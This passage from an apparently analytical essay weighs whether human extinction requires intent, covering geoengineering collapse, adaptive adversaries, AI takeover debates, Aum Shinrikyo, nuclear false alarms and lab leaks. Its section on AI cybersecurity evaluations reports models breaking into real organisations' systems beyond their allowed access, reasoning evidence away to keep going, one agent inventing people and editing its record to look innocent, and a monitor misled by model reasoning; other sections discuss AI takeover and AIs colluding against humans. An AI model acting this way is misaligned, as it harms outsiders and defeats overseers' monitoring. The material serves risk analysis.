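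The particles fall out of the sky within about five years, so operators would have to keep replacing them. If they stopped, the warming that the particles had prevented would happen quickly. The simulations that Baum and colleagues cite show temperatures rising by around 2°C a decade, ten times the rate when they wrote. The longer countries had relied on the particles while still emitting greenhouse gases, the more warming would follow.

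Any working government would have a strong reason to keep spraying, and if one country stopped, others could take over. Ending a scheme with broad international support would therefore take an enormous disaster. Baum and colleagues judge that neither the Second World War nor the combination of the First World War and the 1918 influenza would have been enough, because both left major industrial countries intact. A worse pandemic or a nuclear war might be enough.

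In their scenario, a pandemic kills much of humanity and ends long-distance trade. The survivors gather in farming regions. Harvests shrink as fertiliser and fuel run out, but people have farmed by hand for most of the history of agriculture, and these communities could probably manage if the weather were stable. Instead, the weather shifts, and the crop suited to each region changes every few years. A few very hot days during flowering can ruin a harvest. Without forecasts, farmers can't tell which crop to plant, and the right seeds may be on another continent. In an extreme case, no available crop would survive the season.

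Baum and colleagues conclude that they "cannot rule out" human extinction. They call their discussion exploratory and give no probability. They also consider the possibility that survivors adapt and build a stronger civilisation than before.

There are reasons to expect at least some people to survive. Temperatures would rise only to the level they would have reached without the particles, and large parts of the world would probably remain habitable. Air cools by about 6.5°C per kilometre of altitude, so a mountain village could stay at roughly the same temperature by moving its fields about 300 metres uphill each decade. That would be exhausting, and rainfall and soil would change too, but people have made harder moves. Herders could travel further, and communities that stored grain in good years could survive some bad ones.

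Dispersal, however, works poorly against this kind of disaster. The warming would reach every community at about the same time, just after they had all lost the trade and expertise that might have helped. Even a thousand villages would not have independent chances of survival if they all depended on the same few varieties of wheat.

After a nuclear war, smoke would cool the planet while the reflective particles were falling, so survivors might face several years of severe cold followed by rapid heating. Baum and colleagues think this could be as hard to survive as the pandemic version, or harder. But disasters can also partly offset each other. If a nuclear winter came during a period of extreme warming, average temperatures might be less extreme than under either disaster alone.

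Nobody in such a sequence has to want extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a faulty warning system that leads a country to launch nuclear weapons because it wrongly believes it is under attack. A geoengineering scheme might then fail in the resulting collapse, and the last communities might starve. Engineers would have made a mistake, commanders would have been trying to defend their country, and governments would have been trying to protect people from climate change. Humanity would have died out without anyone intending it or taking follow-up actions against the survivors.

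This outcome is hard to rule out, so the claim that extinction always requires deliberate pursuit is too strong. It is still unlikely. Countries would first have to depend heavily on geoengineering, and a collapse would then have to stop every country able to continue it. Hunger would then have to kill herders, fishers and mountain farmers as well as people who grow grain on the plains. Baum and colleagues recommend cutting greenhouse gas emissions, which would leave less warming for the particles to mask, and building communities that could feed themselves through a global disaster. Such communities would be more useful if they stored seeds for several climates, because their fields might soon be too hot for their usual crops.

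## Whether a capable adversary could overcome those defences

An adaptive adversary watches how people defend themselves and changes its plan to get round their defences. It might seek out the islands where people were still growing food, whereas soot from a nuclear war would spread regardless of where they were. Humanity's survival of eruptions, plagues and famines is therefore weaker evidence that it would survive such an adversary.

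### Why opponents differ from storms

Terrorism researchers Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) found in *Nature plays with dice* that the best way to divide a limited defence budget among several sites depends on whether chance or an opponent decides which site suffers. If chance decides, the best policy is to spend the money where it reduces harm the most. If an opponent decides, it is better to spread the money so that the most vulnerable sites become less vulnerable. Neither policy matches the common practice of giving each site a proportional share.

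For example, a government might have $10 million to protect two towns from a disaster that will strike one of them. Without protection, the disaster would kill 100 people in the larger town or 80 in the smaller one. Each million dollars spent on the larger town would save eight lives if the disaster struck there, and each million spent on the smaller town would save four if it struck there instead.

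| How the government spends the money | Deaths if the larger town is hit | Deaths if the smaller town is hit | Average for a storm equally likely to hit either | Deaths if an attacker sees the defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the larger town | 20 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| In proportion to the unprotected losses | 56 | 62 | 59 | 62 |
| Half on each town | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Protecting only the larger town is the best plan against the storm, but it is the worst against the attacker, who would strike the other town. Keeping the budget secret would help only if the attacker could not guess how it was spent, and many would guess that a government protects its largest town first.

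Zhuang and Bier (2007) make a related criticism of the "all-hazards" approach, which favours measures that work against every kind of disaster. They say it does not explicitly consider how terrorists would respond to those measures, and focuses more on emergency response than on prevention. Stored grain and self-sufficient villages are all-hazards defences that would help after an eruption or a war, but an opponent could find out where they were.

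The attacker in the example needs only one weak point, but someone trying to kill everybody has to succeed everywhere, which favours the defenders. A single surviving refuge would prevent extinction if it held enough people for the population to recover.

Opponents also have weaknesses that hazards lack. GIT Sicherheit's *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis* points out that governments can inform, deceive, deter or distract terrorists, which they cannot do to a hurricane.

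### Second attempts and combined disasters

A storm passes, but an opponent can come back. If 100 refuges each had an even chance of surviving an attack, and their fates were independent, the chance that one round of attacks would destroy them all is less than one in 10³⁰. After ten rounds, each refuge would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of still standing, and the chance that all of them had fallen would be

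(1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.91

This is why follow-up actions matter so much in RAND's analysis. But the result depends heavily on how likely each refuge is to survive a round. If that chance were 80 percent, the chance that ten rounds destroyed them all would be about 1 in 86,000. Both a persistent adversary and the people in the refuges would learn from the adversary's failures.

RAND's researchers accept that a capable adversary might combine methods. How much this would help the adversary depends on whether the methods miss the same people. If two disasters each left one person in a thousand alive, about 8,200 people would survive both if survival in one were independent of survival in the other, but 8.2 million would if the same remote communities escaped each time. Remote communities are likely to escape most disasters, so if nobody targeted the survivors, their number would probably be closer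 to 8.2 million. An adversary could reduce it by aiming the second disaster at the people who had escaped the first.

An adversary could also choose when disasters happen. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* models the years from 2025 to 2075 and finds that the world would recover from even a very severe single catastrophe within 25 years. With three to five catastrophes at about the same time, and a modest assumption about how they worsen one another, the model puts humanity on a path towards extinction through economic decline alone. That is weak evidence about extinction, because an economy can shrink greatly without everyone dying. The finding about timing is more useful, because an adversary could deliberately combine disasters that would rarely coincide by chance. If four unrelated disasters each had a 10 percent chance of happening in a given decade, all four would happen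 in that decade only one time in 10,000.

### Taking control first

The analysis so far assumes that people are free to defend themselves. The Existential Risk Observatory thinks RAND was wrong to assume this. It objects that RAND's researchers tried to predict the behaviour of something far more intelligent than they are, and that they measured how hard it would be to kill everyone when they should have considered how hard it would be to take power.

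Conquerors seldom kill all the people they want to rule. They show their strength and destroy enough of their opponents' ability to resist. The Observatory gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which by its count killed 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, then surrendered. The deaths amounted to about 0.01 percent of its population, which would be about a million people at the scale of the world today.

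According to the Observatory, an AI might need even less force because it could use the media to convince many people that they had no reason to resist. It could also pay people to work for it. Its control would probably last, so it could then cause extinction by any means and at any pace, if that were its goal. The Observatory concludes that RAND left out a large part of why leading AI scientists worry about extinction and should redo the analysis.

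A commenter on the reply objected that this changed the question. Losing control would not make nuclear weapons any better at wiping out humanity, and RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques that might kill everyone. The commenter also thought critics should start by describing a strategy that would work. A defender of the reply responded that whoever rules a population can do what they like with it, as past genocides show, and that an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plan.

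The commenter is right that the Observatory changed the question, but the new question matters for the argument about survivors. Closing a border, storing food and hiding are choices, and a ruler could forbid them or find out about them. But RAND's claim about intent still holds. The Observatory says extinction could follow a takeover "if desired", so somebody would have to desire it, unless the side effects of the AI's industry killed people anyway.

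Conquest is often harder than the Dutch surrender suggests. The 0.01 percent figure counts only deaths from the bombing of Rotterdam, and the five days of fighting killed several thousand Dutch soldiers and civilians in all. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the same war, roughly 14 percent of its population, and did not surrender. People also give up more readily when they expect to live, so an AI that people believed would kill them all could not count on a quick surrender.

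The occupation after the surrender gives the Observatory's argument more support. The occupiers took over population records and a working civil service, and murdered about three quarters of the country's 140,000 Jews. Thousands of others survived in hiding until Allied armies arrived. If an AI controlled the whole world, there might be no outside army to rescue people in hiding.

The claim that an AI would have no need to hurry depends on how secure its control was. If two million people lived outside its control, with a natural growth rate of 1 percent a year, and it found and killed 5 percent of them each year, it would take about 350 years to kill them all. If there were a 1 percent chance each year that people or a rival AI ended its rule, its chance of lasting that long would be only about 3 percent. If the annual chance were one in 10,000, its chance of lasting would be about 97 percent.

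Vermeer has since studied whether people could stop an AI that had escaped control. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that his November 2025 paper examined several global-scale technical countermeasures and found none reliable. All were highly uncertain, could do enormous damage themselves and would be very hard to carry out. That makes the Observatory's worry about permanent control harder to dismiss and preventing a takeover more important than planning to reverse one.

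In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), the same worry leads one contributor to a study of human resilience to reject the study's questions because they assume humans will go on existing. The contributor expects AI to surpass human intelligence in roughly five years unless something changes. The objection is stronger against plans that consist only of coping with change than against defences that would make a takeover harder.

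### Defences that improve too

Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues in *My response to AI 2027* that people might have much better defences by the time an AI could attempt any of this. He is responding to a widely read scenario from April 2025. In one of its two endings, a powerful AI covers the land with factories, comes to see people as an obstacle, kills most of them with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

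Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the leading AI becomes almost godlike in this scenario while everybody else's defences stay about the same. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI could turn fields into factories by 2030, the second strongest could fit the world's buildings with air filters and sensors.

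An epidemic grows only if each patient infects more than one other person on average. Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission 18-fold.

Measles is one of the most contagious diseases, and each patient infects around 15 others where nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction would stop it from spreading, but a tenfold reduction, the low end of Buterin's range, would not. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the measures don't overlap, but someone who stays at home after a warning gets no benefit from the filters at work.

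Buterin does not think people would win such a war cleanly, and he calls it extremely dangerous. His more modest aim is to deter an attack, since an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk one that would probably fail at least in part. Deterrence works only against an opponent that weighs its chances, so it would not prevent an accident.

He is also more optimistic than most experts about computer security. A powerful tool for finding software flaws would favour attackers if no one else had it, but if everyone had it, developers could find the flaws before releasing their programs. He proposes countering manipulation by giving people AI assistants that are loyal to them and can warn them about misleading arguments.

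Buterin says that all these defences depend on local authorities, rather than one dominant AI, running physical security. Any dominant AI would also have to be unable to disable everyone's defences at once or persuade people that they needed none. He therefore wants AI capabilities spread widely enough that nobody gets far ahead, and prefers protecting potential victims to relying on a single power that hunts for threats. He still favours slowing the development of superintelligence to allow more time to prepare.

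Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, reposted Buterin's essay as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). In the comments, he pointed out that in the ending Buterin criticises, nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the assistants meant to protect people might serve the other side. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, added that the defensive technology would have to come from AI, and that the best AIs in the story are all allied with one another. They could fail to produce a defence that threatened their plans, or produce a poor one.

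Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might improve, was more hopeful. He thought developers could ask human experts which defences mattered most and become suspicious if their AI overlooked a good one. Kokotajlo doubted they would agree on what the omission meant, since organisations neglect worthwhile projects for many innocent reasons.

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would build the defences in time. He asked why nobody had already made an AI that could talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged. His example is a fair warning about relying on defences that don't exist yet, but it is weaker evidence about what governments would do if they believed everyone's life was at stake.

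Several AIs might restrain one another even if none of them cared about people. In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden thought they would more likely cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter suggested that one of three such AIs might do better by siding with humans in return for 80 percent of future resources instead of a third. Someone pointed out in reply that people could neither check that the AI was keeping the bargain nor punish it for cheating.

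Much of this disagreement depends on how far ahead the leading AI would be. Kokotajlo thought a defender six months behind would probably lose, while Davidson thought six months would matter little, because building the infrastructure for a takeover would take years. Buterin explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the advantage from a given lead depends on how AI abilities grow. If every AI's abilities grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between the leader and the rest stays constant, but if the growth rate rises, the ratio increases.

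If abilities doubled once a year, an AI six months ahead would always be about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If they doubled every month, it would be 64 times as capable. Building factories and air filters would probably take longer than improving software, so a defender could be far behind in planning but only slightly behind in equipment.

Kokotajlo conceded that events would probably be messier than his scenario, and that a war was easier to imagine than one clean strike. He still thought humanity's position would be grim if governments and companies trusted an AI that was deceiving them. A war would be more likely than a single strike to leave survivors, who might then have to hold out against further attacks.

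### Who would keep the power on?

RAND's researchers noted that an AI that killed everyone would lose the people who keep it running. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had developed this argument in a 2023 essay for Noema magazine. One species usually drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and they thought none of these applied to AI at the time. They argued that AI depends on people for its energy, chips and networks, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, so a superintelligence would presumably want to preserve them.

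To do without people, an AI would need to automate mining, shipping, power generation, chip manufacturing, data centres and cable-laying, and all the repairs these require. Richards and colleagues describe each major step towards this as a natural checkpoint where people could intervene. They expect robots to improve far more slowly than software, which developers can copy almost instantly.

Companies have their own reasons to automate these industries, so society might pass the checkpoints without treating any of them as a warning. But most of the work was still beyond robots in late 2026. On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's most capable model for controlling robots. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the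 line needed. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports a 96 percent success rate but notes that the company did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the robot's speed.

Results on other chores varied much more, according to the technology outlet 智东西, in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

| Task | Success rate of the earlier model | Success rate of Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
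|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

These are large improvements, but a repair job may involve dozens of steps. A robot that succeeded at each step 96 percent of the time would complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 44 percent of the time. If it noticed each failure and could try once more, its chance of finishing would rise to about 97 percent. A second try would help less if the failure did lasting damage, such as breaking a turbine, than if the robot had only dropped a bracket.

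Companies are also testing whether general-purpose language models can operate robots. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Their performance depends heavily on how they connect to the robot. Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that developers had already trained.

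Robots are learning faster than Richards and colleagues expected. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews a researcher who set difficult tasks for robots, including spreading peanut butter and inserting a key. Robots completed them within months, but they had learned from people, who demonstrated each task hundreds of times by operating the robots by remote control. In July, The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* judged that machines were still far from tidying a room as easily and competently as a person.

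RAND's point about maintenance therefore still held at the end of 2026. Axios reported that the International AI Safety Report judged current systems unable to cause a loss of control, which supports RAND's point. But that judgement came before the models released in November, and neither it nor RAND's point is much evidence of what AI will be able to do in ten years.

Even with suitable software, somebody would have to manufacture the robots. If an AI started with 100,000 robots and needed 100 million to replace its human maintainers, getting there would take about ten years if the number doubled annually, or five if it doubled every six months. That would give people time to notice, though a growing robot industry might look like ordinary economic progress.

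An AI that had already taken control could make people do the maintenance, and even build the robots that would replace them. Its dependence on people would give it a reason to delay killing them, but would not prevent a takeover. It would have a reason to protect only the people it needed, such as engineers and power-station workers. Herders in the Sahara would contribute nothing to its upkeep and would have to rely on being hard to find.

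## What the record shows about malice and accident

Nobody has caused human extinction, so we can't test either view directly. But people have plotted to kill on a vast scale, warning systems have falsely reported attacks, and germs have escaped from laboratories. These events are evidence of how often malice and error come close to causing a large disaster.

### People who want humanity to end

Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, asked whether terrorists could destroy humanity and why any would want to. They define existential terrorism as action by any group or individual outside government that might cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation, even if the terrorists don't intend that result.

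Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three sets of beliefs that might lead a group to attempt human extinction. Cathartic utopians think that a corrupt world must end before a better one can begin. Extreme environmentalists think that other species can flourish only if humans, or at least human civilisation, disappear. Strong negative utilitarians care about reducing suffering rather than increasing happiness, and the philosopher R. N. Smart noted in 1958 that this could justify a "benevolent world-exploder" who ends all suffering by ending all life. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted negative utilitarianism.

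Some individuals almost certainly want everyone dead. If one person in ten million did, that would be about 820 people. But Kallenborn and Ackerman think a lone individual would find it much harder than a group to cause harm on this scale, and the members of a group usually need to share a motive. Few ideologies could persuade several capable people to work towards the death of everyone they know.

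Many of the groups that come closest to seeking human extinction want some people to survive. The radical environmental group RISE hoped to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of revolutionaries. Many apocalyptic believers expect a chosen few to live through the cataclysm, and people who share the views of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", would settle for destroying civilisation. None of them is deliberately pursuing extinction in the strict sense, because their goals include survivors. If such a plot did cause extinction, the plotters would have misjudged their own chances of survival.

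Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three ways in which terrorists could contribute to extinction or collapse.

| Pathway | Example | Must the terrorists want extinction or collapse? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Releasing an engineered disease, or provoking a nuclear war between states | Yes | It takes extraordinary ability |
| Sabotage of protective measures | Spoiling a mission to deflect an asteroid | Not always | Another danger must already be close |
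| Wider disruption | An attack leads governments to ban research that they later need against a natural pandemic | No | A long chain of events has to follow |

Researchers have concluded that the likelihood of terrorists causing harm on the scale of human extinction is "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term". An attack would need expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist group, or even one with a state's support. Sabotaging efforts to prevent a catastrophe might need only modest skills, but the opportunity seldom arises. Terrorists who disrupted a climate summit would only delay it, and astronomers know of no large asteroid due to hit the Earth soon, so there is no mission to deflect one that terrorists could sabotage.

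The verdict dates from 2023 and lists artificial intelligence among the advances that might lower the barriers. It is therefore a judgement about how capable terrorists were then, and could go out of date quickly.

Overreaction could also cause wider disruption. If a government removed the safeguards from a powerful AI so it could hunt down a terrorist group, the AI might escape control, which neither the terrorists nor the government intended.

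### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a group that had both apocalyptic aims and substantial resources. It began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse. At first he taught that his followers could avert it, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about.

According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Aum seems to have turned to mass violence after the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which it spent millions of dollars and won almost no votes. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, around two dozen properties there, and offices in three other countries. The head of its biological weapons programme had studied virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

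On 20 March 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. The attack injured thousands of people and killed 13, about one in every 440 million people then alive.

Aum's biological weapons did even less harm. The cult repeatedly tried to spread two biological agents between 1990 and 1993 and apparently made nobody ill, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues used insiders' accounts to explain the cult's difficulties in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012). Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never obtained a harmful strain. He adds that the cult would probably have failed at several later stages anyway.

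The cult's money and its members' degrees did not make up for their lack of practical experience with living organisms. The cult was also easily distracted. Some members visited an archive in Serbia to research earthquake machines, and others were fascinated by guns that would turn people into atoms.

Asahara eventually decided that the American government had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time. Several prominent Americans drew the opposite lesson from Aum and, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Terrorists have used such weapons since, but not on the predicted scale.

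Aum's failure is good evidence that money and fanaticism are not enough, but weaker evidence about what a competent group could do, because Aum was unusually inept. The authorities also gave it a lot of time. When neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of its buildings, the police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack. Bleek notes that the cult kept trying despite its failures, and that the lack of consequences for earlier crimes emboldened it.

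Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that failed attempts are a biased sample, since a successful one might lack whatever made the others fail. This is a fair point, but to cause extinction a group would have to kill hundreds of millions of times as many people as Aum did, and learning from Aum's mistakes would close only a small part of that gap.

### False alarms of nuclear attack

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. It had misread sunlight on high clouds, according to History Revealed's *The Soviet soldier who saved the world*. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm was false and told his superiors so. In the popular version of the story, he prevented a nuclear war.

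Pavel Podvig, an expert on Soviet nuclear forces who writes the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), thinks Petrov acted admirably but doubts that he saved the world. Podvig says the Soviet Union had arranged its forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Many people assume that it would have launched its missiles as soon as it detected an attack, as the United States planned to do. The Soviet Union was moving towards a policy of launching during an attack, but even that required nuclear explosions on its territory first.

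At least three levels of command stood above Petrov's, and only the highest could have decided to act. Podvig is sure one of them would have recognised the mistake. If none had, he thinks the most drastic step would have been a preliminary order that made retaliation possible without launching anything.

Podvig's account makes the incident look much less like a narrow escape. But it assumes that commanders would have followed their procedures at a frightening moment, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. Podvig himself writes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had stayed silent or confirmed the alarm.

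The United States also had false alarms. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. A posting by the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that NORAD concluded eight minutes later that an attack was under way. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, but the president was not aboard. Kimball (2019) adds that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert.

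Test software had fed a simulated missile attack into the live display, and engineers could not reproduce exactly how it happened. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) also describes false alarms in June 1980, which officials blamed on a 46-cent chip. Routine messages reported that "000" missiles had been launched, but the computer replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines. Commanders called off further action because the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual.

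Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that another false alarm might well happen but that human safeguards left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks Brown was too confident, because officials might have trusted the screens more if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if relations had been worse. Sagan also thinks that by blaming a cheap chip or a misplaced tape, officials avoided asking whether they had designed the whole system badly.

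The alerts also created a danger that Soviet officers might see American forces preparing for war and do the same. When journalists asked about this, an unnamed American official could not rule out a chain reaction, and hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

These cases show that serious errors in warning systems are common and that people caught every one before it led to a launch. This record is some evidence that the safeguards work, but most of the false alarms came when nobody expected a war, so they are a poor test of how the safeguards would perform in a crisis.

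They provide no evidence about extinction, because whether the resulting nuclear war could kill everyone depends on soot, harvests and refuges.

### Escapes from laboratories

In 1977 an influenza virus appeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. It mostly infected people under about 25. Older people had some immunity because they had caught related viruses before 1957, when that type of influenza stopped circulating among humans.

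Geneticists found that the influenza virus that appeared in 1977 was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza mutates constantly, so the virus would have changed far more if it had been spreading for those 27 years. The most likely explanation is that somebody had kept it in a freezer. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall reviewed the evidence in 2015 and thought a vaccine trial was a more likely source than a laboratory accident, but nobody has proved either.

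A commonly quoted estimate puts the epidemic's death toll at 700,000, or about one in 6,000 of the world's population, which is comparable to a bad season of ordinary influenza. The spread is more worrying than the death toll, because researchers who were probably trying to protect people from a disease seem to have started a worldwide epidemic of it, and no one stopped it.

Other escapes involved deadlier germs but spread much less. In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England. It killed one person and infected another before health officials contained it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, more than Aum killed in all its attacks. The outbreak didn't spread further because anthrax rarely passes from person to person.

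The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk was an accident, but the facility had large amounts of anthrax only because the Soviet government wanted weapons. Much of the danger from accidents comes from things people made to threaten each other, so reducing the number of weapons would reduce the danger from accidents as well as from deliberate use.

No known laboratory escape has both spread as widely as the 1977 influenza and been as deadly as smallpox. Whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident remains disputed. If it did, that accident killed perhaps 20 million people, or a quarter of one percent of humanity, which would make it by far the worst technological accident in history.

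Laboratories usually handle deadlier germs more carefully, and people react more strongly to a deadlier disease, so combining the spread of the 1977 virus with a higher death rate would not give a reliable forecast. The case shows that researchers can start a global epidemic by mistake, but not that they could start one that kills everyone.

### AI models that broke into real systems

The most recent evidence comes from AI tests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident and published an assessment of what had gone wrong.

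All four happened during exercises in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected.

| Model | What it did | How it interpreted its situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put malicious software in a public repository, from which 15 systems installed it | Maintained that everything was simulated, despite strong evidence to the contrary |
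| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's systems | Decided that it was using a replica of the internet, and stopped when it realised that it wasn't |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional one | Recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was a permitted target |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon the task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

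In July, Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the exercise and gave it clearer signs that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged that it might do harm but largely carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

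Anthropic found that the models recklessly kept pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. It also found biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no attempt to hide what they had done, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the exercise.

This is a company's judgement of its own products. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had agreed to investigate independently, with access to staff and records.

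The finding about concealment also covers only these four cases. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got more troubling results in separate tests where it deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent invented people to persuade a volunteer to accept harmful code and, when challenged, edited its earlier activity to look innocent. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It concluded that deception had "emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task".

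Together, these incidents are good evidence that an AI can harm outsiders when neither its developer nor its instructions call for it. The argument that an AI might end humanity as a side effect starts from the same kind of behaviour. The break-ins were accidents on Anthropic's part. The extent to which they were side effects for the models depends on what the models understood, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

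An ordinary business decision probably contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Staff found the version without those exercises much more usable, and its safety scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers that decision a mistake.

The incidents are not evidence that AI could cause extinction. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours and affected a few computer systems. The models were instructed to attack something in an exercise, and they ran without the safeguards used in released products. They did not try to keep power or resist being switched off, and they had no control over anything that people need to stay alive. To cause extinction as a side effect, an AI would first have to overcome human opposition, and nothing like that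 happened in these tests.

The harm was small in scale, but a stronger system that behaved the same way could do more. Some results on oversight are discouraging. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's stated reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

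Later models took severely harmful actions less often. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only when they had stated that the situation was fake. They were correct, so it is hard to know how they would behave in a real one.

### How often, and how deadly

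Errors have come close to causing large disasters more often than plots to end the world have. It doesn't follow that accidents are the greater extinction risk. That depends on the number of disasters or attempts in a century, *n*, and the chance that each one ends in extinction, *e*. When the risk is small, the chance of extinction in a century is roughly

*n* × *e*

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the two factors interact.

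| Cause | Number per century (*n*) | Chance that each ends in extinction (*e*) | Chance of extinction per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global accidents | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% |
| Deliberate attempts | 0.5 | 1 in 100 | 0.5% |
| Global accidents, if each is as deadly as an attempt | 2 | 1 in 100 | 2% |

In the first two rows, accidents are four times as common as attempts, but attempts contribute 25 times as much risk. Someone might choose such numbers because an adversary can adapt to defences and go after survivors. In the last row, an accident is as likely to kill everyone as an attempt is, so accidents contribute four times as much risk. With these frequencies, the two causes contribute equal risk when each accident has a 1 in 400 chance of causing extinction.

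As with the collider safety estimates, a small chance that an estimate is wrong can account for most of the estimated risk. If someone is 90 percent sure that *e* for accidents is 1 in 10,000 but sees a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 100, the risk is roughly 0.22 percent a century, about eleven times the figure in the first row.

Historical cases are useful for estimating *n*. The 1977 influenza suggests that researchers can start a global epidemic perhaps once or twice a century, and the false alarms show that warning systems fail far more often than that. The estimate still depends heavily on what counts. If Aum's efforts count as an attempt on humanity, attempts are more common but much less dangerous on average. A researcher who counts every fanatic in *n* therefore can't use a value of *e* that fits only a highly capable adversary.

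We can learn very little about *e* from the same cases, because every one of them left billions of people alive, and no technological disaster has yet killed even a tenth of humanity. If each global disaster had a 1 in 100 chance of causing extinction, humanity would still have about a 5 percent chance of surviving 300 in a row, so it would have to survive about that many before its survival was strong evidence that the true chance was lower. Ruling out a chance of 1 in 10,000 in the same way would take about 30,000 disasters.

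The accidents most capable of reaching everyone have never happened. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, and no physics experiment has started a runaway reaction. Estimates of *e* for those dangers, and for AI that permanently escapes control, have to come from biology, physics and arguments about how an AI would behave.

### What war deaths can add

There have been thousands of wars, and they vary enormously in size, so researchers can use them to estimate how quickly wars become rarer as they get deadlier. They can then extend that pattern to a war that kills everyone.

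In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Grilo (2024) examined estimates of deaths in conflicts from 1400 to 2000. By these estimates, conflict killed about 0.03 percent of humanity in the median year and just under 1 percent in the worst year.

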